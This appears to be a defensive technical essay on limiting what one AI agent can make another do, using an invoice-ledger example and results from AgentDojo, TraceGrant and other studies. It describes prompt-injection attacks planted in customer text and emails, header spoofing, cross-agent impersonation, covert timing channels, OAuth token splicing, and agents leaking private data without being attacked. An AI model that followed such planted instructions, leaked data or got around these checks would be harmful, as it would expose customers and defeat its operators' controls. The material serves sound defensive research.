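*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July specification, requires each tool to have an input schema, which defines the arguments it accepts. Dana's tool could accept only one whole number. She can also add an output schema, which the server's structured results must follow, to restrict the answer to "paid", "due", "overdue" or "refused". The result may also include ordinary text, which the output schema doesn't cover, so she would have to keep other information out of that too.

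A server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Omar's agent would then see one tool and wouldn't learn that a refund tool exists. The server must still refuse any call the agent makes to the refund tool, because the agent could guess its name.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also makes these rules easier to enforce outside the server, because it requires the tool's name in a header, a part of a web request that common network software can read without opening the body. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer organisation ten database queries a minute and to block queries to one region from test machines. Previously, a gateway had to read the whole body of each request to apply such rules, and in most of the cases Körbächer had seen, nobody had written such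 rules.

A server can also have callers copy chosen arguments into headers. The specification advises against this for personal data, because other software on the network can see the headers. A customer number might count as personal data, so Dana would probably have the gateway check the tool's name and the server check the number.

A dishonest caller could exploit having the name in two places. Omar's agent could put `invoice_status` in the header and a call to the refund tool in the body. The new revision requires the server to reject a request whose header and body don't match, but under older versions nobody compares them, so the gateway would approve the request based on its header and the server would run the refund. Körbächer tells companies to have their gateways refuse requests that use an older version or don't state one, or at least send them to software that reads the body.

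The headers don't identify the caller, as the network security company Tigera points out in *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*. Dana's gateway would have to get the caller's identity from the access token and then check that this caller may use this tool.

A tool's name also reveals little if the tool is broad. The specification's example tool, `execute_sql`, accepts any database query, so a gateway that lets a caller use it has allowed everything the database account can do. Dana could make the same mistake by publishing her whole agent as a tool called `ask_ledger`, with one free-text argument. Every caller would still have endpoint access, even though each request would name a function.

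### What products let a creator grant

In May 2025, Microsoft announced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent use another's abilities, so that a maker who has built a good email tool doesn't have to build it again. According to Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, the setting was on by default and made an agent available to every other agent in its environment. Makers could choose which of an agent's tools, topics and knowledge sources to share, but the same choice applied to every caller.

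Makers also couldn't see who had connected to their agents. A call appeared in the caller's activity log but not in the callee's. To demonstrate the risk, Zenity connected its own agent to a customer support agent that sent mail from its maker's account, then used it to send emails that appeared to come from the maker. This attack also depended on maker-provided credentials. Zenity sells a product that shows such connections, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Microsoft may have changed these settings since, so a maker should check both the default and the log before relying on either.

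Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents lets a developer choose the callers more precisely, but not the functions. The developer gives a coordinating agent a list of up to 20 agents it can delegate to. Each entry specifies a version of an agent, which the coordinator keeps using until someone updates the list. A listed agent can't have a list of its own, so work passes down only one level. These rules cover several fields of Dana's grant, namely the caller, the callee and its version, and whether access can be passed on. But each entry is a whole agent, so if the ledger agent is on the list, the coordinator can ask it for a status or a refund.

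According to OpenAI, the "Can chat" access level for ChatGPT workspace agents lets a person view an agent's configuration, including its instructions and tools, as well as chat with it. A support employee with this access to Dana's agent could read how she told it to treat refund requests and which tools it might use for them. Reading this wouldn't let anyone issue a refund, but it would help someone who wanted to write a message that gets around her instructions.

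A builder can restrict what the agent does with its apps, for example by letting it send email only to addresses at one company or read only one document. But the builder sets these constraints on the agent, so they apply to every caller. If Dana blocked refunds, her finance colleagues would lose them too. The constraints also don't filter what an app returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent that can't search email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it through a permitted search.

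None of these products, as described, lets Dana give one caller access to just one function. She can get close by changing what she publishes or what callers have to send.

### A typed operation

Dana could replace free text with a fixed form. Datalite's *A2A Script Binding* documents this approach for tSM, the company's business software. A creator publishes a script as an A2A skill and defines one form for its inputs and another for its result. One of Datalite's examples looks up a single customer's balance, which is very close to Omar's case.

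The caller puts the skill's identifier in the message's metadata and sends the customer's identifier as structured data. Before the script runs, Datalite's gateway checks that the skill exists and is available and that the caller may use it. It also checks the data against the input form and rejects wrong field names, wrong types and anything too large. The result must match a separate form. A creator who changes the inputs, the result or the authorization rules in a way that breaks existing uses must publish a new skill identifier, so callers don't get a different function without knowing it.

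Datalite requires the identifier, and the gateway rejects any message without one. This closes the gap in A2A, but ordinary A2A clients can't call these skills without Datalite's extension. Dana would also have to write and maintain the script and its forms, and Omar's agent could no longer ask anything else. If a customer wanted to know why an invoice was overdue, Omar would have to write to finance.

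If invoice status is a typed operation, Dana may not need an agent for it, since a database query can return the word "overdue" without a model. Datalite recommends MCP when an agent calls a typed tool and gets its result in the same call, and A2A when the work needs progress reports or pauses for more input. By that advice, Dana should publish the lookup as an MCP tool and leave her agent out of the call, which would also leave no model on her side that a line about refunds could mislead.

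Other functions need a model. For example, Omar might want to know whether a customer's written explanation of a disputed payment fits the ledger's records. The request could still name the function and supply the explanation in a fixed field. But the model would read that field and choose which tools to use, so Dana would still need to limit it to the tools the grant permits.

### A separate deployment for each function

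Dana could instead build a second agent whose only tool is the status lookup, and open its endpoint to Omar's agent. Access to the endpoint would then be equivalent to access to the function, because the second agent can't do anything else. Omar's agent could send any text, including a planted request for a refund, but the model would have no refund tool to call.

This works with current products because they already control access to whole agents. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer would list the small agent but not the full one, and turn off the inline agents that a coordinator can define for itself. A2A also lets several agents share one address, distinguished by a field called the tenant. Google Cloud checks the permission to send a message against the tenant, so Dana should be able to let Omar's agent call the status agent without letting it call the full one. Ghumare notes that the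 protocol doesn't define a format for the tenant, so each company has to decide what the values mean.

The main drawback is maintenance. Zenity Labs explains the appeal of Connected Agents by comparing agents with code, where developers who copy the same logic into several places have to fix every bug several times. If finance changed its definition of "overdue", Dana would have to update both of her agents. Where callers refer to a particular version, as in Anthropic's lists, someone also has to update each list before the change takes effect.

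The number of agents needn't grow with the number of callers. If Dana offers eight functions, she needs eight small agents, and a caller that uses three of them gets permission to call those three. She may need more agents if callers need different limits. For example, if sales can look up statuses for its own customers and support can do so only for customers with tickets, Dana needs either two status agents or an enforcement point that can tell the two callers apart.

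Small agents can't combine information the way one larger agent can. Suppose support should be able to find out whether an overdue customer has a payment plan, but nothing about other customers' plans. With separate agents for statuses and plans, Omar's agent could ask the plan agent about any customer, overdue or not. Dana would have to create a third function that checks both records and returns only the combined answer.

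### A declared operation that can only narrow

The third method keeps free text but has the caller state in advance what the text is for. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller lists a skill, the actions it expects and the resources they will affect. In its example, one agent asks another to restart a payment service and declares only that restart in the metadata. If the message leads to other work, the callee refuses that work or pauses the task to ask for authorization.

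The callee can't treat the declaration as proof of anything, because the caller wrote it. AGNTCY therefore sets the rule that a declaration may reduce what the caller was already permitted to do but can't add to it. If G is the set of operations the caller may cause and D the set it declares, the callee should allow only

G ∩ D

Suppose Dana has granted Omar's agent access to invoice statuses and copies of receipts. If the agent declares invoice status, it gets only statuses for that request. If it declares a refund, the callee refuses because Dana's grant doesn't include refunds. Without this check against the grant, Omar's agent could gain the right to issue refunds just by declaring them.

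The rule also means that a declaration adds no protection against a dishonest caller, which can always declare everything in G. It helps when an honest caller has read something harmful. When a customer asks about a bill, Omar's software could attach the invoice-status declaration automatically. If the customer's complaint contained a planted instruction to request receipts, that request would fail even though Omar's agent may request receipts at other times. This works only if ordinary code writes the declaration. If the support agent's model writes both the declaration and the message, the planted instruction can change both.

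Agents could adopt AGNTCY's extension gradually, because an agent that doesn't support it ignores the declaration and behaves as before. Datalite's gateway, by contrast, rejects callers that don't use its extension. But nobody has registered AGNTCY's extension yet, and the project presents its format as an illustration. AGNTCY's working software reads tool names from MCP requests and applies rules to them, and the rules can differ for each calling agent. With A2A alone, nothing checks the operation when one agent hands work to another, so a problem may not appear until the callee has made several tool calls.

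The callee also has to decide whether its work still matches the declaration. If it infers this from the message, the decision depends on how a model interprets the text. Comparing each tool call with the declaration is more reliable, but the creator then has to record which tools belong to which skill.

### One channel for each function in seL4

All these methods depend on gateways, servers and the operating system beneath them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) moves the check into the core of the operating system, using seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines. seL4's developers have proved mathematically that it enforces its access rules in certain configurations. As in Hydra, a program can act only through the capabilities it holds.

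Alhindi runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment. An agent can reach a tool only through a channel that the designer sets up before the system starts. If access to a whole tool would be too much, the designer gives each of its functions a separate channel. In the paper's example, a team of agents uses a bank tool to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent has a channel for approving payments and another has one for making them, so neither can complete a payment alone.

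Each channel has a badge, a number that the kernel passes to the tool with every call and that the caller can't change. A table written when the system is built maps each badge to an agent and a function, so the tool can identify both without relying on anything in the request. If Dana's ledger worked this way, support would have a badge for status lookups, and finance would have separate badges for status lookups and refunds. Omar's agent could name any function in the text of its request, but if it had no refund channel, the kernel would refuse a refund call.

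Alhindi tested the design on the banking and messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The test had 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, each run three times with GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. In one version the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other it had channels only for the functions its task needed. The model saw the same list of functions in both versions.

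| Result | Channels for every function | Channels the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The kernel refused 2,095 calls that the misled model attempted during attacks. The fall in completed tasks wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss. Some tasks probably failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel refused the call. Showing the model only the functions it may use, as an MCP server can, might prevent some of these failures.

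Alhindi also simulated an attacker with complete control of the agent, with a script that made every call the attack required. The script succeeded in 248 cases when it had every channel. With the limited set, the kernel blocked 181 of these, or 73%. The other 67 used only functions that the task needed.

About half of the successful attacks on the misled model used the money-sending function to pay the attacker. The agent needed that function to pay a bill, and a channel doesn't limit who receives the payment. Similarly, a status channel wouldn't limit which customer Omar's agent asks about.

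The 7% figure is close to a best case. Alhindi took each task's functions from the benchmark's own solutions, while a creator who writes a grant before knowing the task would probably allow more. Dana's grant covers one fixed function, so she is nearer to the best case than most creators. The prototype ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that the proofs don't cover, and Alhindi didn't measure its speed. The channels can't change after the system starts, so Dana would have to rebuild the system to add a caller, which would be inconvenient for a company whose agents change often. Most existing agent software also can't run in these compartments without changes.

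Agents in this design still hand work to one another as free text. The kernel guarantees which agent sent a task but doesn't check the task's contents. Alhindi showed the consequence by emailing the supplier-payment team a genuine invoice and a planted note about a new bank account. The agent that read email had no access to the bank, but in 23 of 40 runs other agents passed the note along to the coordinator, which did have access. In seven runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account details.

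Alhindi had predicted this path before running the team, by tracing which agents could pass text to which others. The fix replaced the agent that read email with a small program that had no model and returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This was one attack on one team, but it suggests how much a typed operation can help when one agent reads text from strangers and another can move money.

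## Keeping private tools and data out of reach during a call

Suppose Dana also lets Omar's agent call the function that needs a model to judge a customer's written explanation of a disputed payment. A request has passed every check at the endpoint, and the ledger agent's model is now reading the explanation. The model has to choose tools and produce an answer, and the same deployment also connects to the refund system, Dana's mail and everyone else's invoices.

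### What an instruction can and can't do

Dana could tell her agent to answer only questions about the customer named in the request. As with an instruction about refunds, only the model's training leads it to favour her instruction over a conflicting one in the customer's paragraph. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions. But they wouldn't rely on it alone, because it only makes each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker who fails can try again.

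*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 272,000 prompt injections in which some attacks succeeded against each of 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Omar's agent may call 600 times in 30 days. If every call carried a planted instruction with an independent 0.5% chance of working, the lowest rate in the test, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. Few customers would try this, and real attempts aren't independent, but a determined attacker would learn from each failure.

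*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches more directly, by testing one agent that had only a written plan for each task and another whose plan was enforced by software. Attacks succeeded in 3.27% of cases against the agent with only a written plan and in none against the agent under enforcement, compared with 9.64% for an agent with no defence. The agent with only a written plan still broke the task's requirements in 42.40% of runs, but it completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the agent under enforcement (83.98% against 80.71%).

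A check outside the model can also fail if it is in the wrong place. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email salary data to an outsider. Software with access to the user's task can refuse both the salary lookup and the email because neither is part of that task, without having to recognise the text as malicious. A check at the mail service has only a valid token and an outside address to go on, and the address might be legitimate. A check close to the model has more information, but another agent might reach the mail service by a route that bypasses that check.

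Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. Dana's enforcement point between the model and its tools identifies the request as coming from Omar's agent. A read-only ledger account would block a refund even if a call got around that check.

### One call, step by step

When the endpoint accepts a request, Dana's software starts a new session and reads the list of permitted tools from the grant. For the dispute function, these might be two lookups, one for a customer's invoices and one for their payments. The model gets descriptions of only these two tools. It could still output the name of a refund tool, perhaps copied from the customer's paragraph, so the program around the model also refuses any call to a tool the grant doesn't permit.

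The software should fix the set of available tools before the model reads anything. A tool server can change what it offers at any time, so Liao and colleagues' system ignores any tool that appears or changes after the system has listed the server's tools.

Next, the program checks the values in each tool call. Liao and colleagues treat values that determine what an action affects, such as an account or a recipient, more strictly than values that only carry content, such as the text of a message. In Dana's lookups, the only value is the customer number, which the endpoint has already checked. The program can fill in 1187 itself, so the model never chooses the customer.

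If the call passes, the program hands it to a proxy, a separate program that holds the ledger credentials and adds them as the request leaves. Anthropic's placeholders, described earlier, work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a developer can replace a key while agents are working, and the agents use the new one from their next call. Limiting a key to approved sites is too coarse for Dana, because a lookup and a refund may both go to the ledger's address. Her proxy should accept requests only from the program that checks tool calls, and should add the read-only account's credentials to lookups.

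When a call ends, the software keeps the call's text and files away from later callers. The model can't do this itself, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, because developers train most models on conversations with a single user. A model that handles several callers in one context therefore can't reliably track which information belongs to whom. The paper cites a test in which agents leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions.

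*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes two ways that data crosses between organisations sharing one agent. A conversation can carry material from one turn to the next without a fresh permission check. Document search ranks results by relevance, regardless of permission. If the ledger agent searched old correspondence for "disputed payment", it would find the letters that matched best, whoever wrote them. The search should return only relevant documents that the grant allows for this call.

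Separate storage doesn't prevent every privacy violation. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that pass information between several users, with no attacker involved, and found that dividing their memory moved privacy violations elsewhere instead of ending them. No arrangement in the study reached an acceptable level of privacy. But those agents had to exchange users' data to finish their tasks. Dana's functions never need one caller's data to answer another, so separation should work better for her.

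### A contract that software enforces

Liao and colleagues built TraceGrant for agents that have to read untrusted text to do their work. In their example, a user asks an agent to find out who owns a project and send that person a report. The user has authorized the email but doesn't know the address, and the shared workspace that contains the address may also contain planted instructions.

Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model drafts a contract from the user's request and the tool descriptions. The contract lists what the agent may do, what it must do, where each important value has to come from, and how to tell whether an action worked. Ordinary code then checks the contract for gaps and contradictions. In the example, the contract allows one email with the specified report and leaves the recipient blank, to be filled only by a particular workspace query. Text in the query's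 result can supply the address but can't add a second email or change the report.

The software compares each proposed action with the contract, the evidence so far and the number of actions left. If the action passes, the software issues a certificate that is valid for one call with exactly the proposed values. After the call, it checks what the tool actually did, and it accepts the agent's report of success only after it has confirmed every required step this way.

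A called agent can't use the first step unchanged, because TraceGrant treats the user's request as trusted, and Dana can't fully trust a message from Omar's agent. She would have to derive the contract from her grant instead.

Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant with six other defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Alhindi also used. Progent and AgentSpec check actions against written policies. CaMeL, FIDES and IsolateGPT restrict how untrusted content can spread, and Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal. All of them ran with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 cases with one.

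| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.28% | 73.10% | 9.64% |
| Progent | 73.62% | 60.60% | 1.52% |
| CaMeL | 75.30% | 76.40% | 1.48% |
| AgentSpec | 55.84% | 53.30% | 2.54% |
| IsolateGPT | 72.62% | 58.10% | 2.03% |
| FIDES | 56.91% | 53.31% | 0.42% |
| Task Shield | 68.54% | 61.79% | 2.24% |
| TraceGrant | 80.71% | 77.32% | 0.00% |

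With TraceGrant's protection, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than five percentage points, and the average task took 30.2 seconds instead of 22.9. Liao and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, so those scores need some caution. When Muruaga ran Progent with handwritten policies, no attack on it succeeded either. That test is closer to the situation of a creator like Dana, who writes her own rules for one function.

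On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded in 85% of 400 cases against an undefended agent and in none against TraceGrant. These attacks add a hostile tool to the agent's set, and TraceGrant had recorded its list of tools before the hostile one was added. The result is good evidence for fixing the permitted tool set before a call, but little evidence about the rest of the contract.

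Liao and colleagues also tested how much the per-call checks add to the contract. They sent 82 improper tool calls directly to the enforcement point, including calls that used values from the wrong source or reused a single-use permission. TraceGrant refused them all. With the same contract but no check on each call, the system refused only 11.4%.

They also tried 100 attacks whose designer knew how TraceGrant worked and could see each contract. Two succeeded. In one, the attacker had altered a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the account number came from the right document but was false. In the other, the contract didn't restrict an optional field for the recipient. Yet human annotators had compared the contracts for all 97 tasks with their own and found none that allowed too much. People who write such limits by hand may well overlook an optional field too.

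The altered bill matters for Dana's dispute function because customers can write text that ends up in the ledger. For example, a customer could type "paid in full" in the reference line of a bank transfer. Dana's lookup should take the payment status from the field that the accounting system maintains, and the model shouldn't treat a customer's note as proof of payment.

### Permitted actions in forbidden combinations

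TraceGrant, by Liao and colleagues, checks whether an action has the right target but relies on other software to keep private content out of messages. An agent with permission to read confidential files and email outsiders can therefore still leak those files. Muruaga's system guards against such combinations by recording the types of action an agent takes in a session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The record is kept outside the model, so no text can erase it.

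Some leaks take more than two steps, so the system also accepts forbidden sequences of three or more actions. For example, an agent could read a confidential file, copy it into another document and then share that document with a colleague who shouldn't see it. The list needn't be long. Muruaga used three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences for each area of work.

Muruaga proves that no series of allowed actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, given three assumptions:

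- The list is complete. Every forbidden outcome must need at least one pair of actions that appears on it.
- The software checks actions one at a time. If it checked a read and an email at the same moment, neither would be in the history yet, and both would pass.
- The list doesn't change during the session.

If a forbidden outcome occurred, both actions of some pair on the list must have run. But the software would have refused the second action because the first was already in the history, so the outcome can't occur. Almost all the difficulty is in meeting the first assumption, because someone has to think of every outcome in advance and sort every tool into the right type. The proof also doesn't cover pairs that a task exempts from the list before it starts, which is allowed if the user explicitly wants both actions.

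Muruaga tested the first assumption on InjecAgent, a benchmark that includes 544 attempts to steal data. None succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. Of the benchmark's 510 attacks that do harm directly, 60.4% still got through, because they needed only a single permitted action with the wrong values. Stopping those attacks requires checking the values, as Dana's grant does.

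In the AgentDojo test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Across 609 cases, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the system, depending on the task, and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed records or bookings. Both reductions depended mostly on a separate check that each action fitted the declared task, and attacks that resembled the task got past this check.

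The system reduced usefulness more than TraceGrant did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. In banking tasks without approval, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0%. The 13.9-point loss is more relevant to Omar's agent, which may call at night when nobody may be available to approve actions, though a function with two lookups has few combinations for the system to block.

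Muruaga's history covers only one session, so an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It creates a conflict for Dana, whose software starts a fresh session for every call to keep callers' data apart. She can avoid the conflict by having the model start afresh for each call while the enforcement point keeps a record of each caller's past actions.

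### The answer as a way out

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't necessarily stop it from revealing private data in its answers. OpenAI lets builders write action constraints for ChatGPT agents by describing a restriction in ordinary language and reviewing the rule that the software generates. These constraints don't filter what the app returns. If a builder restricted the agent to one customer's invoice, the model would still receive the address and bank details on it and could repeat them.

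To analyse such cases, Surapani and colleagues draw two graphs. The first records who holds authority and who passed it on, and here would run from Dana to her agent. The second records where information came from and where it can go, and would run from the ledger and the customer's paragraph into the model's context, then to Omar's agent. A tool appears in both because an agent needs authority to use it and takes in whatever text it returns. Before allowing a call, the software should check whether Dana's authority covers it and whether the text that prompted it was allowed to do so. If an answer contains bank details, only the second graph shows the problem, because the authority recorded in the first is valid.

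Agents that work together often share more than they need to, even when nobody attacks them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's entire medical record to another agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business with five models. Private data that the task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memories. A single agent doing the same work leaked in 43.2% of its final answers, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the answers but moved leaks into messages and memories outside them. The paper counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even inside one company, so these figures don't show how often outsiders got the data.

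Their models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones still leak. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% of ordinary tasks and leaked private information in 45.0%, which rose to 54.1% over repeated runs. The same model leaked less in a different framework, so the software around the model also mattered.

A filter can catch some leaks of private data if it knows who will receive each message. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested such a filter on 485 scenarios without attackers. Adding agents to a two-agent system exposed protected information to the new agents, which had no right to it, in up to 52.2% of cases. The filter looks for protected values in each message and disguises or removes any that the recipient may not have.

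| Treatment of messages | Unauthorized disclosures that remained | Authorized disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that considers the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| Removal of every protected value it detects | 28.3% | 20.5% |

Without any filter, 96.7% of the unauthorized disclosures remained. A filter that considered the recipient preserved far more useful information than one that didn't, with almost the same protection. But more than a quarter of the disclosures still got through, and in 95.5% of those the software had failed to detect the protected value. Such values are easy to miss in free text because a model can paraphrase them.

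Dana doesn't need to spot anything if she limits what the model receives and how it can answer. Her lookup can return only the fields the function needs, so bank details never reach the model, and she can restrict the answer to a few fixed forms.

### How much a fixed answer can carry

Information theory puts a number on this. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies a standard result to agents: if software restricts a reply to a fixed set, the reply can carry no more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies, whatever someone has persuaded the model to do. Dana's status function has four replies, "paid", "due", "overdue" and "refused", so

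log₂ 4 = 2 bits a call

20 calls × 2 bits = 40 bits a day

The usual amount is lower because some replies are more likely than others. If 90% of the replies were "paid", 5% were "due" and 5% were "overdue", the average reply would carry about 0.57 bits.

Forty bits is little, but enough to hold a ten-digit telephone number, which takes about 33 bits. At two bits per reply, a model that chose its replies freely could spell one out in 17 calls. For the status function, Dana can prevent this by having ordinary code copy the status from the ledger into the reply. The dispute function needs the model's judgement, but its replies can still be limited to "fits", "doesn't fit", "unclear" and "refused". The model could then misuse its two bits, but only to reveal something about the one customer whose records it can see.

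Free text can carry much more. A reply of 1,000 characters, each chosen from the 95 on an English keyboard, could carry up to about 6,570 bits, which is more than Omar's status calls could carry in five months. Normal English carries much less per character, but a misled model doesn't have to write normal English. If Dana doesn't limit the length of the reply, there is no upper bound on how much it can carry.

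The same reasoning can cover messages between two agents. *L3M* (2026) describes a private agent that can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can search the web but can't see the code. The private agent sends the researcher a question of fixed length, k bytes. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z what is already public. Then

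I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The first two terms measure how much the outgoing traffic and the private agent's messages reveal about the code. The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it received, which is at most k bytes (8k bits), however many searches it runs.

This works only if the messages have no other way to carry information. Their length, number and timing can all be signals if they vary, and *L3M* doesn't yet enforce a limit on these. In Dana's case, if someone could reliably distinguish eight delays before a reply, each call could carry three more bits, bringing the total to 100 bits a day. *AgenticOS* (2026) recommends sending messages at fixed intervals and padding them to a fixed size, which reduces these signals but doesn't eliminate them. Dana could hold every reply until ten seconds after the request.

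Even a reply that stays within a limit on bits can do harm. "Overdue" carries at most two bits, but it may be exactly what a customer wants to keep private.

### Many small answers

Answers that are harmless one at a time can reveal more together. If Omar's agent asked about customer 1187 every day for a month, it would learn roughly when she pays her bills. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this compositional leakage, and includes cases where several agents' replies each follow the rules but together disclose something that no single reply does. Databases have long had the same problem with totals. Someone allowed to ask for the total owed by all customers in a town, and then by all but one of them, can find that customer's debt by subtraction.

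A single agent can also leak private information when it combines the results of several tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that privacy instructions in the prompt had limited effect, and that training reduced the leaks but didn't end them.

Adding random errors to each answer is a common way to protect figures such as amounts owed, but it can fail against repeated questions because the errors tend to cancel out. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), 16 queries let an observer reconstruct a private value four to five times more accurately than when the software added the error once and reused the result. Dana couldn't add random errors to statuses, because a customer who has paid needs to be told so.

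Counting is more practical. *PlanTwin* (2026) keeps a running total for each object, such as a file or a customer record. Every field has a weight that reflects how easily it could identify the object, and the software adds the weight of each newly disclosed field to the total:

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o)

Here o is the object, Δₜ(o) is what the reply at turn t newly discloses about it, and B(o) is the total after T turns. The software blocks any reply that would take the total over a set threshold. Dana could similarly allow three status lookups per customer in 30 days. *PlanTwin* presents the method as a practical rule, not a full guarantee, because somebody has to choose the weights.

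*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) deducts an amount for each answer from a budget measured in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. In the test, private documents contained a secret code, and the assistant was asked for it 48 times. Without a budget, the assistant revealed the code 46 times. With the paper's main method and a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it never revealed the code. The 16-nat budget had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers, most of which used less than that. But step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems used 52 to 72 nats on average. The deduction is an upper limit on what an answer reveals, so a long answer can use up the budget while revealing very little.

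Each of these budgets covers only one calling system. If support, sales and marketing each have a grant for 20 status calls a day, together they could collect 1,800 statuses in 30 days while each stays within its limit. If all the answers ended up in one spreadsheet, the graph of information would show it, but the graph of authority would show only three proper grants.

In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that fully limits accumulated access. They rated ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, and this was the only requirement for which none scored above "partial". Only two families scored "partial": tracking how information flows and recording where it came from. In their view, there is still no way to decide how much information a task justifies in total, across every call and tool that contributes to it.

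Dana can at least count each customer's lookups across all the grants she has issued. If other people in finance also issue grants, the count would have to move to the ledger, which receives every lookup. But the lookups arrive there under the service account alone, so Dana's software would also have to identify the caller each lookup was for.

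## How a grant is carried, passed on and withdrawn

The software that checks a call needs access to the grant's terms. Omar's agent calls one endpoint inside the same company, so that endpoint can keep Dana's grant in a table, and the agent only has to prove its identity. But the ledger has no access to that table, and every lookup reaches it under the same service account. A service at another company would have the same problem. When the software checking a call can't read the table, the caller has to send proof of the grant, usually in a token.

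### A token that names the person and the agent

One established method is token exchange, an extension of OAuth. A program sends a token it already holds to an authorization server and receives a new one for use at a particular service (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*).

Suppose customer 1187 signs in to the company's website and asks about her bill. The support agent sends the server her sign-in token, along with a token that identifies the agent itself. If the server's policy allows the exchange, the server signs and returns a new token with these contents:

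```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "customer-1187",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://ledger-agent.example.com",
  "scope": "invoice.status",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The fields give the issuer (`iss`), the person represented (`sub`), the acting agent (`act`), the intended recipient (`aud`), the permitted action (`scope`) and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (`exp`). The customer's number comes from her login, so the endpoint doesn't have to rely on a number that the support agent's model found in an email.

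If the support agent sent only the customer's token, the new token would have no `act` field, and the endpoint couldn't distinguish the agent from the customer. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and use "delegation" only when the token identifies both the customer and the agent.

The token's standard fields don't cover most of Dana's grant, including open tickets, the daily number of calls, the permitted tool set and the form of the answer, and each service decides what its scopes mean. The endpoint would still need a table of the grant's terms, and would use the token to find the right row. It would also have to compare the scope with the requested function, but A2A messages have no standard field for naming that function.

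The standard also does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. An agent that requests several scopes for several services in one token is requesting every scope at every service. For example, an agent that wants to read the ledger and send mail might request `read` and `send` for both systems in one token, but it would then also be requesting permission to read mail. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

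The ledger agent could exchange the support agent's token for one addressed to the ledger. The new token would name the ledger agent as the current actor and list the support agent as an earlier one, so the ledger could see which caller a lookup was for. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, however, a service may base its access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are informational, so a ledger that followed the standard could record that the support agent had asked for the lookup but couldn't refuse it for that reason.

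### Tokens from different delegations

In February 2026, a participant on the OAuth mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, described a weakness in token exchange. The attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, points out that the server checks the person's token and the agent's token separately, and that the standard doesn't require it to check that the two tokens belong together.

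In one of the write-up's examples, Dr. Patel, a hospital oncologist, uses a notes agent that calls a lab-results agent. Dr. Kim, in radiology, uses an imaging agent that calls a report-writing agent. An attacker who controls the notes agent could send the server Dr. Patel's token together with the report-writing agent's credential, perhaps copied from a shared log. Both are genuine, so the server could issue a properly signed token that lets the report-writing agent act for Dr. Patel, who never gave it any work.

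According to the write-up, companies use the history of earlier actors in audits and to check whether a person was involved, so it matters even though defenders of the standard could reply that it is only informational. The false current actor still seems the greater danger, because services grant access based on the current actor.

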